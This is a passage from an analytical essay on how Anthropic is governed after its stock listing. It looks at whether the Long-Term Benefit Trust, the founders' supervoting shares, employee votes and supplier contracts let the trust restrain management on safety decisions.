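The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of its management and investors. Neither group can vote out a trustee, so trustees have more security than a director whom the founders elect.

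But the founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in the first selection might help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. It could do both, because founders who care about the mission will look for trustees who share their view of it, and such trustees may find it hard to notice when that view is wrong.

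Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026.

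Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current members know a lot about public institutions, national security and science. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic's registration statement lists first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have. They can ask specialists for advice and elect directors who have the knowledge they lack. But Theranos's directors were distinguished too, and they relied on the founder to tell them whether the technology worked.

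### How long the trust took to fill its seats

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and said it would gain the right to elect directors in stages. Under the schedule the company described in 2024, the trust could choose three directors on what was then a five-member board, starting that November. The trust was slow to use this right. It had elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 but did not add a second director, Reed Hastings of Netflix, until May 2025. Chris Liddell followed in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April.

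Narasimhan's election gave the trust four of seven directors, about 17 months after it could first have had a majority. The majority lasted a few weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post explaining the charter then in force, reports that his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. For at least four months before the listing, the trust's directors therefore could not outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the other two directors elected by shareholders.

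The delays don't show that anyone prevented the trust from acting. Good directors for an AI company are hard to find, since many people who understand the business work for a competitor, a customer or a supplier. But trustees who expected to need their majority would have had a strong reason to hurry. They apparently saw no urgent conflict with management, or did not think a majority would help them in one.

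### Who can make the main decisions

The table combines Anthropic's charter terms with the ordinary Delaware rules on boards and mergers.

| Decision | Who can make it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust's directors, if they vote together |
| Stop a model's release | Management, or the board by instructing it | Nobody outside the board |
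| Sell the company by merger | The board and then the shareholders | The trust's directors or the founders |
| Change the purpose | The board and then the shareholders | The trust's directors or the founders |
| Change or end the trust | In October, several classes of shareholder with the trust's consent; now, according to Mowshowitz, founders and employees can overrule it | The trust, unless others can overrule it |

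The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive without any founder's vote. They could not remove him from the board, because the founders elect his seat, so he would still attend meetings with the directors who had dismissed him. His sister and the other founders might also still hold senior jobs. On paper, though, Amodei is much easier to replace as chief executive than Musk, who can block his own dismissal under SpaceX's charter.

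It is less clear who has the final say over a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to leave that decision to the board. The board's general authority over the company should allow it to order a delay, but only if managers tell it about the model in time. The trustees have even less direct power. The filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. To do so, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, which takes time.

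Anthropic's charter, as described in loops, required the company to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives the trustees time to speak to their directors. OpenAI's safety committee has a more useful check, since it can halt a release itself.

The founders and the trust check each other best on a sale or a new purpose, because either can refuse. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not choose a majority of the board. The founders could not accept a generous offer for Anthropic if the trust's directors opposed it, and those directors could not sell the company to a charity or rewrite its purpose against the founders' wishes.

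Anthropic's purpose has changed once, before either group had these powers. According to Willison (2026), the company's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, and almost any product strategy fits a purpose this broad without an amendment.

These vetoes do little to prevent gradual drift from the mission, though they protect it better against a single dramatic change. Anthropic could release models faster, accept customers it once refused or lobby against a safety law, all without selling itself or amending its charter. Each step would go ahead unless the trust's directors noticed it and were willing to object.

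### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz claims that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the trust controls the board only as long as the people it is supposed to supervise consent.

The claim rests mainly on his reading of the filing. The registration statement's summary states only that the employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. These descriptions don't rule out a vote on the trust, but they also don't establish how it would work or whether it could reverse a single decision.

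Anthropic's earlier rules make the claim plausible. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), before November 2025 shareholders could amend the trust's terms either with 75% of certain votes or with majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock. Venture investors' preferred stock normally disappears when a company goes public, so to keep this kind of override Anthropic would have needed another group to replace those investors, and employees are an obvious choice.

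The charter in force just before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock, as loops explains. He inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement three weeks later, according to Rijo.

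An override can be useful because trustees who appoint their own successors might become incompetent, or pursue a cause unrelated to AI, and nobody else could remove them. Requiring the employees' support also stops the founders from abolishing the trust whenever it becomes inconvenient. Employees often know more than trustees about whether a model is safe, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission.

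Employees also own shares, though, and may not distinguish a wrong decision from one that costs them money. Suppose that Larkspur has a similar structure and its trust blocks ten plans, six rightly and four wrongly. If employees judge the plans well, they might help the founders reverse three of the wrong decisions and one of the right ones, leaving eight of the ten outcomes correct. If they mostly resent the effect on the share price, they might help reverse half of each, leaving only five correct, compared with six if nobody could overrule the trust.

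Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor. This keeps rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also means that an employee who leaves for another AI company in protest can no longer vote against what they were protesting. OpenAI's staff had no such votes in 2023, and they defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, with the founders on their side, even if the override turned out to be narrow.

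### Suppliers who own shares without votes

After the listing, Amazon had 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google had 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares slightly reduced both figures. Each owns much more than any founder. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the shares in the private sale. Zinner reports that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

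All these new shares are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no general votes. Anthropic can therefore take a supplier's money without letting the supplier help choose its directors. This is especially important with Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products that compete with Claude. The lack of votes also keeps the largest outside owners from voting on the trust's future. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so suppliers can still sell at full price.

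Their contracts give them a different kind of influence. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and the public version of the contract does not show the targets. Google's purchase at the listing counted towards money it had already promised, and left $10 billion that Anthropic could still request. AMD's money depends on Anthropic receiving and using AMD's chips.

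Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic draws them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow after a year to about $1.09 billion at 9% or $1.14 billion at 13%.

If the trust's directors delayed a model for six months and Anthropic missed one of Google's revenue targets, Google could make the delay more expensive without a vote. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

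### What a safety decision would cost

Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure over many years. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, so those payments would slightly exceed a year of revenue at that rate.

Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after costs. Together that is nearly $250 billion, about three and a half times the payments due in that first year. Delaying a release by a few months would be expensive but would not threaten Anthropic's survival. The later payments put more pressure on the company, because it can meet them only if it keeps growing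 quickly or raises more money.

The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may reduce their returns for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz thinks it understates how much the company would be willing to give up. On his reading, Anthropic would slow the development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry did, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A director who wanted to slow that research would therefore oppose the core of the business plan that investors had just invested in.

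The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so would reduce their own losses from such a decision. At the listing price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a founder who held that many would lose about $2 billion if a delay cut the share price by 10%. A founder who had already given away 80% would lose about $400 million, and the charities or other recipients would lose the other $1.6 billion if they had kept the shares.

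This makes it easier for the founders to put safety ahead of profit. It also makes Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about small stakes more relevant, because the founders would keep all their votes with only about 2% of the equity.

A promise to give money away does not remove the attraction of profit. A founder who plans to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has an unselfish reason to want a high share price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. The good this money could do is a reason to favour a quick release, as it is with the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

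Employees have a more immediate interest in the share price, especially those who plan to sell their shares soon. The trustees hold no equity, so they are the only group with power over the board that loses no money when a release is delayed. Like the board members of a Danish foundation, they also lose nothing if they are too cautious.

### What the company and its investors say

Anthropic says that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its case resembles Page's argument for Google in 2004, because the Class F share prevents new shareholders from demanding quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from that pressure. Unlike Google, Anthropic also has a body outside the founders' control that can replace most of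 the board. Its status as a public benefit corporation legally allows its directors to refuse profit.

The company also publishes more than that status requires. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and promises a report every year. The first ends with a commentary from the trust. The report is useful, but Anthropic chooses what counts as success, and a report on its achievements cannot show how it would behave if the mission became expensive.

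Secrecy was a fair complaint for most of the trust's life. When loops called for the trust agreement in October, outsiders could not tell who could abolish the trust or whether a separate voting agreement restricted its choice of directors. The listing made the trust and founder agreements public, which resolved part of the complaint. The revenue targets and many prices in the suppliers' contracts remain secret, so outsiders still can't calculate how much money a particular delay would put at risk.

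Investors worry instead that they can't control either group. In its filing, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". Before the company published its terms, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, treated founder control and the trust's future as open questions that could raise or lower its rating of Anthropic's governance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the duty to balance profit with the public benefit.

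Any such discount was too small to prevent a successful sale. Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 and then charged $83, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide for retail investors. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day. As with SpaceX, strong demand does not show what investors would have paid if the terms had been better for them.

Anthropic's shareholders have one right that SpaceX's lack in practice. As at any listed public benefit corporation, holders of $2 million of stock (about 24,100 shares at the listing price) can sue directors for failing to balance profit with other interests. Members of the public cannot bring such a suit, and Anthropic has no agreement with a state attorney general like the one that helps protect OpenAI's nonprofit. If the founders and trustees made the same mistake, hardly anyone else could correct it from within the company.

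### What would test the trust

No public case shows the trust overruling Anthropic's management. Management itself decided to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The trust has elected directors and commented on the company's report, but neither action required it to prevail in a disagreement with the founders.

The lack of a public conflict is hard to interpret. Managers may avoid plans they expect the trust's directors to reject, in which case the trust is working out of public view. The directors may have delayed something in private, as OpenAI's safety committee has done. Or the trustees may agree with the founders, either because the founders are right or because people who disagreed would not have become trustees.

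A stock market listing makes some kinds of conflict easier to see. Listed American companies must promptly announce when a director or chief executive leaves, and must say so if a director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates. They do not have to announce that the board postponed a model's release. Outsiders would therefore probably learn about a failed attempt to control management sooner than about a successful one.

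The best test would be a disagreement over a model that is ready for release after a competitor has launched a similar one. Suppose the trust's directors want three more months of safety testing, Dario Amodei wants to go ahead, and the delay would cost billions of dollars in revenue. If the directors got the delay and kept their seats, that would be strong evidence that the trust can restrain the founders. If they gave way after staff threatened to leave, Anthropic would have repeated OpenAI's experience despite its more elaborate share structure. If founders and employees then voted to weaken the trust, the public would learn how far the override goes.

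A smaller test could come much sooner. The trust has to fill its vacant positions, and it could appoint a trustee or elect a director who has publicly criticised Anthropic's approach to safety. The company would give up little, and the founders could show that they accept supervision by people they would not have chosen.
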